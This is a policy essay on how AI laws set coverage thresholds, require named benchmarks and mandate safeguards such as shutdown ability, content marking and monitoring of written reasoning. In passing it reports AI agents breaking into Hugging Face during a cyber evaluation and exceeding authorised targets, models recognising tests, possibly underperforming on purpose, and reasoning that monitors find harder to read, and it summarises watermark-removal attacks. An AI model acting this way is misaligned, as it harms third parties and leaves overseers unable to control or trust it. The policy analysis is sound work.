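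In the first case ordinary products came to exceed the limit, and in the second a company designed its product to stay below it. Either could happen with a training threshold. The comparison isn't exact, because an outdated export limit can block a sale entirely, while crossing the 10^26 training threshold mostly means paperwork, so it matters less if the threshold covers a few models too many. But the federal government could change its export limits by regulation, whereas California's yearly review of its definitions can only produce recommendations to the legislature.

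### Regulating companies by what they spend

Ball and Ramakrishnan would mostly set thresholds for companies instead of models. Their sample wording covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on research and development of general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. They stress that the wording is illustrative, and that a legislature could choose another amount or count only spending on computation.

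They think AI is more like banking than medicine. A drug does not usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory, so regulators can approve it as a product. A bank's safe product can become risky overnight if the bank's processes fail, so much of financial regulation applies to the institution. Some of AI's risks also come from the company rather than a particular model, such as when it fails to protect a secret algorithm or vet its staff. Frontier companies also change more slowly than their models, and a legislator without technical training can follow a budget more easily than a training method.

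The approach also avoids having to decide what counts as a new model. SB 53 requires a report when a developer releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, but developers constantly adjust, combine and extend their models. Under Ball and Ramakrishnan's alternative, a company might disclose at regular intervals whether it has found major new capabilities in anything it is training, storing or running, and file extra reports for major decisions in between.

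A company might try to avoid the threshold by dividing its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already have ways to treat related companies as one, and that with so few companies involved, such a trick would be obvious. Another difficulty is that, under their sample definition, someone has to decide which salaries, chips and failed experiments count as spending on general-purpose AI. Spending thresholds also become outdated as algorithms improve, because reaching the same capability costs less. They may do so more slowly, though, since the leading companies tend to spend the savings on the next model.

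Congress has taken up part of the idea. A discussion draft from June 2026 set a revenue threshold of $500 million, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), introduced in July, keeps 10^26 operations as the entry threshold but also measures revenue and AI spending over 36 months. A large developer has more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending. For a very large developer, the figures are $5 billion and $10 billion. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a forum post on the bill, puts about five companies in the top group. These numbers may change because the sponsor was revising the bill and had not released its full text by the end of November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

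### Two difficult companies

Two hypothetical companies show where the tests differ. The first is a laboratory that spends $2 billion a year on general-purpose AI and has trained a model with 3 × 10^26 operations, but sells nothing. Such a company is plausible, since Safe Superintelligence raised a billion dollars in 2024 without a product. The second is a firm of 40 people with $20 million in revenue that has used 5 × 10^24 operations to build a model as capable as last year's best.

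| Coverage test | Laboratory with no sales | Small firm with a capable model |
|---|---|---|
| California, New York and Illinois | Lighter duties only | Not covered |
| New York's original text | Covered in full | Not covered |
| EU AI Act | Presumed to pose systemic risk once the model is on the EU market | Not presumed to, but the Commission could designate the model |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 text | Lighter duties only | Not covered |
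| Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample test | Covered | Not covered |

The laboratory has no revenue, so SB 53 does not require it to publish a safety framework or tell the state about the risks of using its model internally. It also does not have to produce the report required with each new model, because it releases nothing. It would still have to report critical safety incidents. However much it spends, the laboratory is not a large developer under the FRONTIER Act, because a large developer must pass the revenue threshold as well as the spending threshold.

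Technical change did not create this gap. California's legislators chose revenue to protect startups, and a rich startup benefits along with the poor ones. But the gap matters more now that developers put powerful models to work inside the company before they release them. New York's original text would have dealt with it better, both because it measured spending and because it defined "deploy" to include a developer's own use of a model, apart from purposes such as training and evaluation. A legislature could also keep the revenue threshold and add spending as an alternative, so that passing either one would be enough. (A laboratory inside a large company is a simpler case, since SB 53 counts the revenue of affiliates.)

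The small firm is harder to cover because none of the numerical tests includes it, and lowering their thresholds far enough to do so would bring in many harmless companies. Only the EU can reach it, and only if someone notices the model and the Commission decides to act. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that dangerous capabilities may spread to companies well behind the frontier, and say they have no very good answer for regulating those companies. They still want special rules for the leaders, whose newest models may bring risks nobody has seen before.

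### Why laws still use training compute

Despite these faults, training compute has an advantage over most other measures because developers can know it in advance. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, points out that under its rules the EU expects developers to know before they finish training that a model will exceed the EU threshold, because training takes considerable planning. SB 53 also relies on this, since it covers a company that has started a training run and intends to pass 10^26. A company knows its revenue for the year only after the year ends, so one whose sales jump from $100 million to $2 billion counts as small in California until the following January.

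A test based on computation is also easy to apply, because a developer can add up its own operations without waiting for experts to judge whether a model is dangerous. A test based on dangerous capabilities would be closer to what legislators care about, but Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that it would give developers a reason not to look for those capabilities. They also concede that nobody has devised a better test based on a model's properties.

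These advantages are good reasons to use a threshold to choose which companies a regulator should look at first. They are weaker reasons to conclude, without exception, that models below the threshold need no attention. The test is also much easier for the developer to apply than for anyone else to check. SB 53 requires a developer to publish the languages a new model supports, but not the amount of computation used to train it.

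## Rules that require a particular test

SB 53 requires large developers to assess catastrophic risks but lets them choose the tests. A legislature could instead name the test. Schuett and colleagues give a sample rule that requires developers to evaluate their systems for dangerous capabilities by following a set protocol, but the sample doesn't name the protocol. Anyone drafting a real law would have to specify one, and most of its contents would depend on how models work at the time.

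### What the law has to settle

A test of an AI model is more than a list of questions. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government bodies that test AI, published guidance on automated evaluations, in which software (often another language model) grades the answers. Evaluators have to design a protocol, experiment to find out what the model can do at its best, write the code, run the test and fix the bugs. Two companies that do these things differently can get different scores from the same model. For the scores to be comparable, a law would have to settle five things:

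1. **Task set:** which questions the model gets, and which version of them.
2. **Scoring:** who or what marks the answers, and how many attempts count.
3. **Tools:** whether the model may search the web, run code or keep notes.
4. **Effort:** how long the model may reason, and how hard the testers must work to draw out its ability.
5. **Pass mark:** the score at which something happens, if anything does.

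If a law names the task set and omits the rest, the developer gets to choose the rest.

### How tasks and scoring go out of date

The most obvious problem is that models start getting nearly everything right.

| Test | Tasks | Best score early on | Best score later |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | Visual puzzles with a hidden rule | About 3% (May 2025) | Above 90% (July 2026) |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level mathematics | About 6% (July 2025) | 98% (September 2026) |
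| ARC-AGI-3 | Small games without instructions | Below 1% (March 2026) | 62.7% or 99.9% (September 2026) |

The first two tests each went from nearly impossible to nearly solved in 14 months. FrontierMath Tier 4 consists of unpublished problems that can take a specialist days. Wolf (2025) reported in *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics* that the best score was 6.3 per cent, by OpenAI's o4-mini. Most leading models scored zero, so the test could not distinguish between them. GPT-5 Pro reached 13 per cent later in 2025, and GPT-5.4 Pro 38 per cent in the first half of 2026. In September, OpenAI claimed 98 per cent for GPT-6 Astra.

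When a test has few problems, the scoring rules can decide whether a model reaches a legal threshold. FrontierMath Tier 4 had 48 problems when GPT-5 Pro took it, so each was worth about two percentage points. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, the model solved six problems (12.5 per cent) in each of two runs, and eight different problems (17 per cent) across both. If a law had set a threshold of 15 per cent, GPT-5 Pro would have reached it only if the law counted problems solved in either run.

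The tasks in a test can also contain errors. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that the institute revised FrontierMath in June 2026 to address errors in 42 per cent of the problems. A statute that named the 2025 version would have held developers to the faulty problems. Naming "the latest version" would have avoided this, but it would have let a private institute change a legal test whenever it liked.

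OpenAI found similar faults in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems, even though it had paid programmers to screen them in 2024. In February 2026 it reported that at least 59.4 per cent of the 138 problems that models often failed had grading tests that rejected correct solutions. Those faulty problems make up about 16 per cent of the whole set. OpenAI also found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems. A pass mark of 90 per cent might therefore have failed a competent model and passed one that had memorised the expected answers. OpenAI found faulty tasks in a harder set, SWE-bench Pro, too.

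Keeping the tasks secret helps against memorisation, but somebody has to hold them. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has 28 of the 48 original Tier 4 problems, with solutions. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25 per cent of those 28 and 55 per cent of the 20 that Epoch AI had held back, so there is no sign that access helped. Still, if a law had required this test, one of the regulated companies would have had more than half of the problems in advance.

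Public tasks have the opposite problem. Epoch AI has since announced a benchmark of 68 mathematical problems that had no known solution as of August 2026. It expects published solutions to reach training data eventually. To account for this, it can drop any problem solved before a model's training data cutoff and compare all models on the rest. This seems sensible, but the test shrinks as people and models solve more problems, and a statute would have to allow for that.

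A test suite can also run out of hard tasks. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures the longest task that a model completes half the time, based on how many hours the task takes a skilled human. By May 2026, METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours. A law that required this measurement would have produced the same result, "at least 16 hours", for successive strong models.

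### How tools and effort change the score

Models now often take tests inside a harness, the software that gives the model its task, carries out its moves and determines what it can remember. In September 2026, ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, published *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which gave two scores for the same model, one from each of two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company and lets the model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's own features, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condense long conversations.

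| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Effort hardly mattered in the second harness, but in the first it moved the score by 45 points. (Oddly, the model did better with no reasoning than with a little.)

OpenAI had already complained about the Standard harness in July, when GPT-5.6 Sol did badly. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the older messages, the score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. OpenAI has an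 obvious interest in a harness that gives its models higher scores, but ARC Prize's later results with Astra are consistent with this finding.

ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score. The Standard harness gives a fair comparison between companies, and the adapter is closer to what OpenAI's customers get. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how the press, including TNW in its own launch coverage, compared Astra's 99.9 per cent from the adapter with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent from the Standard harness. The fair comparison was with Astra's Standard score of 62.7 per cent. A statute that required developers to publish a score without specifying the harness would invite the same mistake.

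The choice of tools raises similar questions. Epoch AI allows web search on FrontierMath because the problems are not public. GPT-5.4 apparently found a 2011 preprint that gave it a shortcut to one of them. Allowing search may be a flaw in a test of mathematical originality, but it would be realistic in a test of whether a model could help somebody build a weapon, since the attacker can search too.

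If a law had required ARC-AGI-3 without specifying the harness or effort level, OpenAI could have truthfully reported any score from 17.5 to 99.9 per cent. Developers want high scores on public benchmarks, and OpenAI looked for the settings that would produce one. The problem is worse in tests of danger, because a high score might delay a release, which gives the developer a reason to stop looking early.

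### A statute from 2025

Suppose a state had passed a law requiring every large developer to run FrontierMath Tier 4 before releasing a model and to publish the score, so that officials could see which models were pulling ahead. Suppose also that the law had followed the same timeline as California's SB 53, which was signed in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026.

For a few months this works, and officials can see that GPT-5.4 Pro solves far more problems than GPT-5 Pro did. In June, Epoch AI corrects errors in the test problems, but developers have to keep using the old versions until the legislature amends the law. In September 2026, about eight months after the law took effect, Astra gets nearly everything right. The test still separates Astra from weaker models, but officials can no longer use it to tell whether a later model is better than Astra, because there are almost no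 marks left to gain.

If the statute had named ARC-AGI-2, the requirement would have stopped working in July 2026, after about six months. If New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, had named both tests, models would have saturated them before any developer had to run them.

The result is different if the law attaches a consequence to the score. Suppose developers needed an outside security review for any model that scored above 50 per cent. Astra would have needed a review, and so would every better model after it. As weaker models caught up, the law might have required too many reviews, but it wouldn't have missed the strongest models. This version has a fault unrelated to ageing, because nobody has shown that a model starts to need extra security when it gets half marks in advanced mathematics.

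### How far this carries to tests of danger

None of these benchmarks measures whether a model could help somebody cause a catastrophe. Their designers also picked tasks just beyond what models could do, so models were likely to catch up. A test of danger is based on a hazard instead, so models might take longer to do well on it, or might do well from the start.

The cybersecurity tests that OpenAI reported for Astra suggest that some tests stay useful for longer than others. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, compared Astra's results with those of GPT-5.6 Sol. The score rose from 78.5 to 100 per cent on ExploitBench and from 30.3 to 42.4 per cent on ExploitGym. A legislature that had to choose between the two tests in advance would have needed some luck to pick ExploitGym, which can still measure improvement.

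A perfect score on a test for a dangerous ability can still be useful, because it is evidence that the model has that ability. A low score is reassuring only if the testers tried hard to get a high one. Once every leading model scores near the top, no developer can use the test to argue that its model is too weak to be dangerous, so the question becomes whether its safeguards work.

Some hazards also appear after a law is passed, so a statute from 2025 could not have named the test that OpenAI built after an incident in July 2026. During a cyber evaluation, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The new test measures whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 per cent of the time without its production safeguards, and Astra never did.

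Models may also recognise that they are being tested. Since 2025, developers and outside testers have reported that leading models sometimes mention this in the reasoning they write before answering, and that some behave better when they do. How often models recognise a test is hard to measure, because they can do so without writing it down. Recognition matters most in tests of behaviour. Astra's clean record could mean that it stays within its limits or that it noticed the test, and OpenAI's percentages alone do not show which. A model might also deliberately do badly on a test of its abilities. A statute that required the same test for years would probably make recognition easier, because descriptions and examples of the test would accumulate in training data.

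### China's question banks

China has put more numbers into its testing requirements than the United States or the EU. The main documents are *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (TC260-003, 2024), from the national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, and its successor, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (GB/T 45654-2025, 2025). The successor took effect on 1 November 2025. Both apply to companies that offer generative AI to the public, whether or not their models are at the frontier.

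Each company writes three banks of questions and tests its model on a random sample from each.

| Question bank | Minimum size | Minimum sample | Required result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions to test for unsafe content | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% of answers contain none of 31 listed risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | Model refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | Model refuses at most 5% |

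The third bank is one of the better ideas in either document, because a model that refused everything would fail it despite a perfect score on the second bank.

Both documents contain the same numbers but give them different status. TC260-003 put them all in its main text, where it required the results and recommended the 2,000 questions. The main text of GB/T 45654-2025 keeps only the 90 per cent. For refusals, it tells companies, without setting a rate, to refuse obviously extreme questions and obvious attempts to draw out illegal content, and to answer all others. The sizes of the banks and the refusal rates moved to an appendix of reference methods. The letters GB/T also mark the whole standard as recommended, although it supports the official process in which companies file their services with regulators. Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which translated the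 standard, considers it unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are in such a competitive industry.

This design avoids most of the problems of a named test. The standards fix the size and coverage of the question banks, but the company writes the questions and should update them at least once a month. The 2025 standard extends the banks to images, audio, video and every language the service supports. It also lets each company set and announce its own limit for users who enter illegal content. Under TC260-003, companies were to act against users who did so three times in a row or five times in a day.

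The weakness is that the company sets its own exam. The standards list 31 types of risk and ask for at least 50 questions on each of the 17 political and discrimination risks, and at least 20 on each of the other 14:

(17 × 50) + (14 × 20) = 1,130

The company can distribute the remaining 870 questions as it likes, and it can make any of the 2,000 easy. TC260-003 also allowed a company to use different measures if it could prove they were just as effective.

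Agents are the technical change most likely to weaken these tests, because the pass rate depends on what the model's output contains. An agent could delete a customer's files and still pass if its report contained nothing prohibited. The tests were also narrow from the start. The 31 risks include subversion, pornography, discrimination and copyright infringement, but not help with making weapons. TC260-003 told companies to watch for AI that might deceive people, copy itself or help create biological or chemical weapons, but it set no test for these risks, and the 2025 standard leaves that instruction out.

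The design seems fairly durable for its own purpose. The government decides what counts as illegal content, so the list depends more on politics than on how companies build models. A pass still shows that a service meets a minimum standard on questions its company considered relevant.

### Europe's state-of-the-art clause

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, but it doesn't name a particular test. Standardisation is in tension with keeping up with the state of the art, because agreeing on a standard takes time, and by then the best researchers may have moved on to newer methods.

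The voluntary Code of Practice puts more weight on the state of the art. Under the European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), companies that sign accept that they will often need methods that are at least state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. An appendix covers elicitation. As the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises it, testers must use methods that minimise the risk that they underestimate the model or that it deceives them. The methods must also match what potential misusers can do and how the developer expects customers to use the model. Examples include changing how long the model can reason, giving it tools, and fine-tuning it.

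This wording could handle the harness problem without an amendment. A developer that sold an agent with a memory, but tested it for danger in a harness that discarded its reasoning, would struggle to argue that the test matched the expected use. A developer that relied on an exhausted benchmark would have similar trouble.

But such a rule is harder to enforce than one that names a test, because officials have to know the current best methods, and experts may disagree about them. Outsiders can do some of the checking, but only of what developers publish. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, compared models from eight developers against the appendix, looking at, for instance, whether the developers reported varying the model's reasoning time.

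The clause will stay current, but the protection it gives will depend on the quality of the available methods. In 2026 a developer could have run METR's tasks perfectly and still not known how long a task its model could complete. Similarly, if no method can reliably detect deception, a developer can use the best one available and still miss it.

### When a named test is worth requiring

Named tests make it easier to compare developers. NAAIMES lists consistency among the strengths of automated evaluations, and ARC Prize keeps its Standard harness so that it can compare companies fairly. If each developer chooses its own tests, the public may get reports that nobody can compare. A rule that names a test is also easy to enforce, as prescriptive rules generally are.

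These advantages last longest when the law uses the test as a minimum check on a hazard that stays the same. Suppose a law lists a few nerve agents and requires developers to ask each new model 300 times, in varied wording, how to make them. Developers must test the model with the tools customers get, and a single usable answer blocks its release. The chemistry of sarin will not change, so the questions should remain relevant for decades. The pass mark must also suit the hazard. China's minimum refusal rate of 95 per cent would let a model answer 15 of the 300 questions, which may be tolerable for offensive remarks but not for instructions for making sarin.

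Even a perfect result would prove less than it seems to. If a model has a 1 per cent chance of giving a usable answer each time, it will still get through all 300 attempts about one time in twenty:

0.99^300 ≈ 0.05

Attackers will also try things that the 300 questions don't cover, and developers will train their models on questions like these. Officials will therefore learn less from a pass each year, though a failure will remain alarming for as long as people can make nerve agents.

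Requiring a particular test works much less well for cyberattacks. Companies repair the flaws that attackers use, and attackers find new ones, so a fixed set of exploits from 2025 would increasingly measure whether a model can break into outdated software.

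## Rules that require a particular safeguard

A test can show that a model is dangerous, but preventing the harm requires a safeguard. A legislature could directly require a particular safeguard, such as a way to switch the model off or a hidden mark in the images it generates.

### Three levels

A law can prescribe how the developer trains the model, what safeguards the product puts around the model, or what the organisation must be able to do. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra describes safeguards of all three kinds.

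| Level | Safeguard for Astra | What a rule requiring it would assume |
|---|---|---|
| Training | New training techniques that make the model harder to jailbreak | The same techniques suit later models |
| Product | Automated monitoring for misaligned behaviour whenever the model uses tools for customers | The developer runs the model and can see what it does |
| Organisation | An alignment evaluation that can block the model before staff use it | The developer controls who gets access |

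Rules usually go out of date in that order. The training techniques were new in 2026, so a statute from 2025 could not have named them. A statute that named them now might, like the hypothetical rule about human feedback, hold developers to them after something better appeared. The monitoring rule would survive a change of training method, but it would stop working if customers ran the model on their own machines. The organisational rule would work as long as a company still controlled its model.

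There are exceptions at every level. A rule that kept images of child sexual abuse out of training data would make sense however developers trained their models. At the product level, Colorado's Chatbot Safety Act will require a company's chatbot, from January 2027, to tell people that they are talking to software and to remind them during longer conversations (National Law Review, *The Statute Was the Threat. The Rule is the Invoice*, 2026). That duty doesn't depend on how the chatbot works, and it would become pointless only if customers had their own AI agents talk to the chatbot for them.

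An organisational duty can also be fragile. California's vetoed SB 1047, which AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) reproduces, would have required operators of large computing clusters to check who their customers were. It defined a cluster by the speed of its internal network and a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second. At that capacity, training a model with 10^26 operations takes about 12 days:

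10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 10^6 seconds

If better algorithms reduced the computation needed to 10^24 operations, a cluster one-hundredth the size could train the same model in the same time, and its operator would have no duties.

The usual order seems to depend on how much of the method a rule has to specify. Training rules tend to specify a technique, while organisational rules can often require an ability without specifying how to achieve it.

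### Utah's signature law

In 1995 Utah became the first state to pass a comprehensive law committing it to one technology for signing electronic documents. The signer signs with a secret number called a private key, and other people check the signature with a matching public key. A trusted third party, called a certification authority, confirms whose key it is.

Advocates of biometric methods criticised the approach early on. According to FindLaw's *Public Key Infrastructures and “Digital Signature” Legislation*, they thought it foolish to make public-key signatures the only legally recognised way to authenticate a document, because that would discourage other inventions. They also objected that a few companies owned the necessary patents.

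The amendments listed in the Utah Legislature's *S.B. 20*, the 2006 repeal bill, show that the state replaced most of the Act's sections only a year after adopting it. According to the National Notary Association's *UT Senate Bill 20*, Utah repealed the Act because the method never became popular there and because two other laws, one of them federal, took a neutral position on technology in 2000.

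Utah had misjudged whether people would want to obtain keys and certificates. Nobody had broken the cryptography, and websites still rely on the same general method. Utah's notaries could use digital signatures even after the repeal. A legislature can choose a sound technique and still be wrong about the institutions and habits the technique depends on.

The federal law was the Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce Act, or E-SIGN. Its definition, available from the government's publishing service GovInfo, covers any electronic "sound, symbol, or process" that a person attaches to a record with the intent to sign it. Under the U.S. Code, states may write alternative procedures, but these may not require a specific technology or give it greater legal effect. (States can still choose a technology when they buy things for themselves.)

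E-SIGN's wording has lasted much better than Utah's, but it also achieves less. Under its definition, a typed name can be a signature even if it gives little evidence of who typed it. Utah's system was supposed to establish the signer's identity, which is a harder problem. Laws on AI safeguards have more in common with Utah's law than with E-SIGN, because they are meant to ensure that a safeguard works, and legal recognition alone won't do that.

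### Shutting a model down

SB 1047 would have required a developer, before training a covered model, to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown." This meant stopping the training, as well as the model and all its derivatives if the developer controlled them. The developer would also have had to write down when it would do this, and consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure.

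The duty assumes that the developer controls the copies that could cause harm. That was already untrue in 2024 for developers that published their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone can download and run published weights, and the developer can't stop those copies. Such a developer would still have complied with SB 1047, because the definition left out copies it didn't control. This limit was in the bill from the start, but it matters more as published models become more capable.

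SB 1047 also required cluster operators to be able to shut down machines that certain customers were using to train or run models. Such a shutdown might have stopped some copies of published models from running. But the duty applied only when a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model, and running a model takes far less.

If a large group of agents all depend on a model on the developer's servers, turning off the model stops them all. Knowing when to turn it off is harder. METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, which lasted from 11 to 13 July 2026. OpenAI worked out only on 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out, so even a perfect off switch would have been no use before then. An agent can also leave ordinary programs running on other people's computers, and these can keep running without the model.

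Shutting down every copy of a model also cuts off every customer. In ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio warns that businesses could lose essential workflows overnight. Charlotte Wilson of Check Point, another security company, says that AI runs on so many phones, laptops and networks that somebody would first have to find it all. Her objection is strong against a switch for AI in general, but weaker against one for a single company's hosted model.

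A similar bill in Congress, the AI Kill Switch Act, was introduced in July 2026. It would direct the Department of Homeland Security to require companies to keep the ability to stop or shut down their systems, and the department could order a shutdown after certain incidents. But the bill covers only systems that a company offers to others, and only incidents outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic Leadership* (2026) points out. The sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the attack on Hugging Face, yet it might not have applied to that attack, which began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. SB 1047 would have handled this case better because its shutdown duty covered unreleased models.

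In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Frazier (2026) argues that lawmakers have not made clear who would use a kill switch, what it would turn off and when its use would be justified. Lawmakers would need to answer these questions even if the technology did not change.

The shutdown duty keeps most of its value for models that developers host themselves. A company that has to build the switch in advance will presumably stop its model faster than one that has to improvise. In July 2025, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection also proposed a much weaker duty, under which developers would disclose whether they could shut down a model under their control (*SB 53*, 2025). That wording could last indefinitely, but a developer could comply by answering no.

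### Marking what AI makes

The EU, California and China all have laws on marking AI-generated content, but the laws differ in how much of the method they prescribe. The EU's rules are already in force (Baker Botts, *AI Legal Watch*, 2026) and can apply to companies outside the EU when people inside it use the output.

| Law | Content | How to mark it | How well the mark must survive |
|---|---|---|---|
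| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Text, images, audio and video | In a machine-readable format that makes the content detectable as artificial | Robust and reliable as far as technically feasible |
| California SB 942 | Images, audio and video | A hidden disclosure with specified information, such as the provider's name and the time of creation | Permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove, as far as technically feasible |
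| China's labelling measures and standard GB 45438-2025 | Text, images, audio, video and virtual scenes | A visible or audible label in many cases, plus a hidden label in the file's metadata | No set level, but malicious removal is illegal |

Article 50 mainly prescribes a result. California also prescribes what information the hidden mark must contain. China comes closest to prescribing a technique. For example, the text of a visible label on an image must be at least 5 per cent as tall as the length of the image's shortest side. China's basic hidden label is metadata, the descriptive information stored with the file, though companies may also add a watermark to the content itself.

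The Chinese rule about label size is very specific, but it probably won't go out of date, because it sets the size relative to the sides of the picture. The metadata rule should also remain easy to follow, but converting a file or uploading it to a website often removes the metadata, as it did before the rule existed.

Watermarks are harder to remove, but researchers have managed it. *UnMarker* (Kassis and Hengartner, 2025) describes an attack on image watermarks that needs no access to the detector. It reduced the best detection rate to 43 per cent for watermarks that change the structure of the image, which are among the hardest to remove. Shamshad and colleagues (2025) won a watermark-removal contest by erasing 95.7 per cent of the watermarks with little visible damage to the images. These results suggest that a watermark can't reliably expose a forger who wants to hide where an image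 came from. They don't show that ordinary users remove watermarks, since these attackers were skilled.

The phrase "as far as technically feasible" keeps the European and Californian duties compatible with this research. The law requires more as watermarks improve, but it may require less as attacks improve, and companies can then comply while giving the public little protection.

Marking laws also assume that the developer controls how people generate the content. A person running a published image model can often just delete the part of the program that adds the watermark. Another weakness may grow with time. If phones and word processors use AI for nearly everything, a mark that means "AI was involved" will appear on holiday photographs as well as forgeries, and people will learn little from it. (Article 50 partly anticipates this with an exception for standard editing.)

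Platforms can still use the marks to label unaltered content automatically.

### Monitoring written reasoning

Developers run automated monitors over the reasoning that models write before answering or acting, looking for signs that an agent is about to do something unauthorised. Suppose a state had made this monitoring compulsory in 2025 for every agent that uses software tools.

The rule would depend on models doing their important reasoning in writing, and on that writing giving a fair picture of what they are doing. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor reliably than its predecessor's. Legislators could have foreseen something like this. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*, several OpenAI researchers co-wrote a paper in mid-2025 that described such monitoring as valuable but "fragile".

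Changes in model design could weaken the assumption further. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model could make future...* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Astra partly uses a design that passes information through the same layers several times without producing text in between. OpenAI's researchers replied that they had limited the technique to keep the model's reasoning legible. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, thought monitoring might become harder anyway, for reasons unrelated to such designs.

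Under the hypothetical law, a developer could keep running its monitor, storing the logs and stopping every agent the monitor flagged. Its compliance record would look the same as before, even though the monitoring protected people less.

The text would still be worth keeping. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, told Kahn that reading the agents' reasoning was one of the few ways to piece together what happened in the attack on Hugging Face.

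A better rule would require developers to detect unauthorised actions by their agents. It would list written reasoning as one source of evidence. Developers would have to measure how well their methods worked on each new model, and add others if the results got worse. OpenAI says its findings show the importance of auditing methods that go beyond written reasoning.

A serious argument supports the opposite approach of requiring legible reasoning and forbidding designs that destroy it. *Suspicious Minds* (O'Keefe and Winter, 2026) argues that making AI more capable must not reduce people's ability to scrutinise it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, fears that other companies will take illegible designs further. He told Pachocki that the industry needs a common standard with "thoughtful technical specifications". Such a rule would try to prevent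 one kind of technological change, so the arrival of illegible designs would make it more relevant.

But it would be expensive. Kahn cites studies in which the newer design matched the performance of standard models with 50 to 90 per cent less computing power. Companies outside the law's reach could use the cheaper design, while those inside it would pay for the older one. Officials would also need a definition of legible reasoning that a developer couldn't satisfy with tidy but uninformative text. Without one, developers could give up an efficient design and still produce reasoning that tells a monitor very little. If someone can write such a definition, naming a technical property may be wiser here than waiting to see what the industry does.

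### Why require safeguards at all

Safeguards act directly on the hazard. If an agent breaks into a company's servers, a working shutdown can end the break-in, whereas reporting it only informs officials. Reporting may lead to better safeguards later, but only if somebody reads the reports and acts on them.

Good safeguards can also be expensive. OpenAI says that monitoring Astra's use of tools for customers takes significant computing power. A rival that left out the monitoring could charge less, so a careful company may find it hard to keep paying for protection that customers don't notice. If monitoring is mandatory, the company's competitors have to pay for it too.

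A safeguard can be worth having even if it won't last. Suppose a required filter blocks 80 per cent of dangerous requests in its first year, 40 per cent in the second and 10 per cent in the third. If there are equally many requests each year, it has blocked 43 per cent of them over the three years:

(80 + 40 + 10) ÷ 3 ≈ 43

The law would have this benefit only if it let developers use better protection alongside the filter, and replace the filter once it was no longer worth running. Much of the harm from an outdated safeguard comes when the law allows no other, as critics of Utah's digital signature law feared.

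In the ITPro article, Darren Guccione of Keeper Security makes a similar case for kill switches. He accepts that a switch wouldn't make AI secure by itself, but thinks it would set an emergency baseline for developers to meet.

### Wording by function

To stay meaningful as the technology changes, a rule can specify what a safeguard must do without specifying how it works. But such a rule risks becoming a goal, which leaves officials to judge whether a company has done enough.

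SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down "promptly" and to take reasonable care to implement "appropriate safeguards" against critical harm. The shutdown duty was more definite, though someone would still have had to decide how fast "promptly" was. An official couldn't have enforced the other duty without deciding which safeguards were appropriate.

A legislature could remove most of that doubt by requiring a developer to stop every copy it controls within 30 minutes, and to prove it can do so in a yearly drill. An official with a list of the copies and a watch could check compliance. The rule would still be prescriptive, but it could survive several changes in how companies run their models because it names no switch, server or software. Security controls are a middle case, because an official can easily check some functions, such as keeping former employees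 out of a system, but not others, such as resisting a skilled spy.

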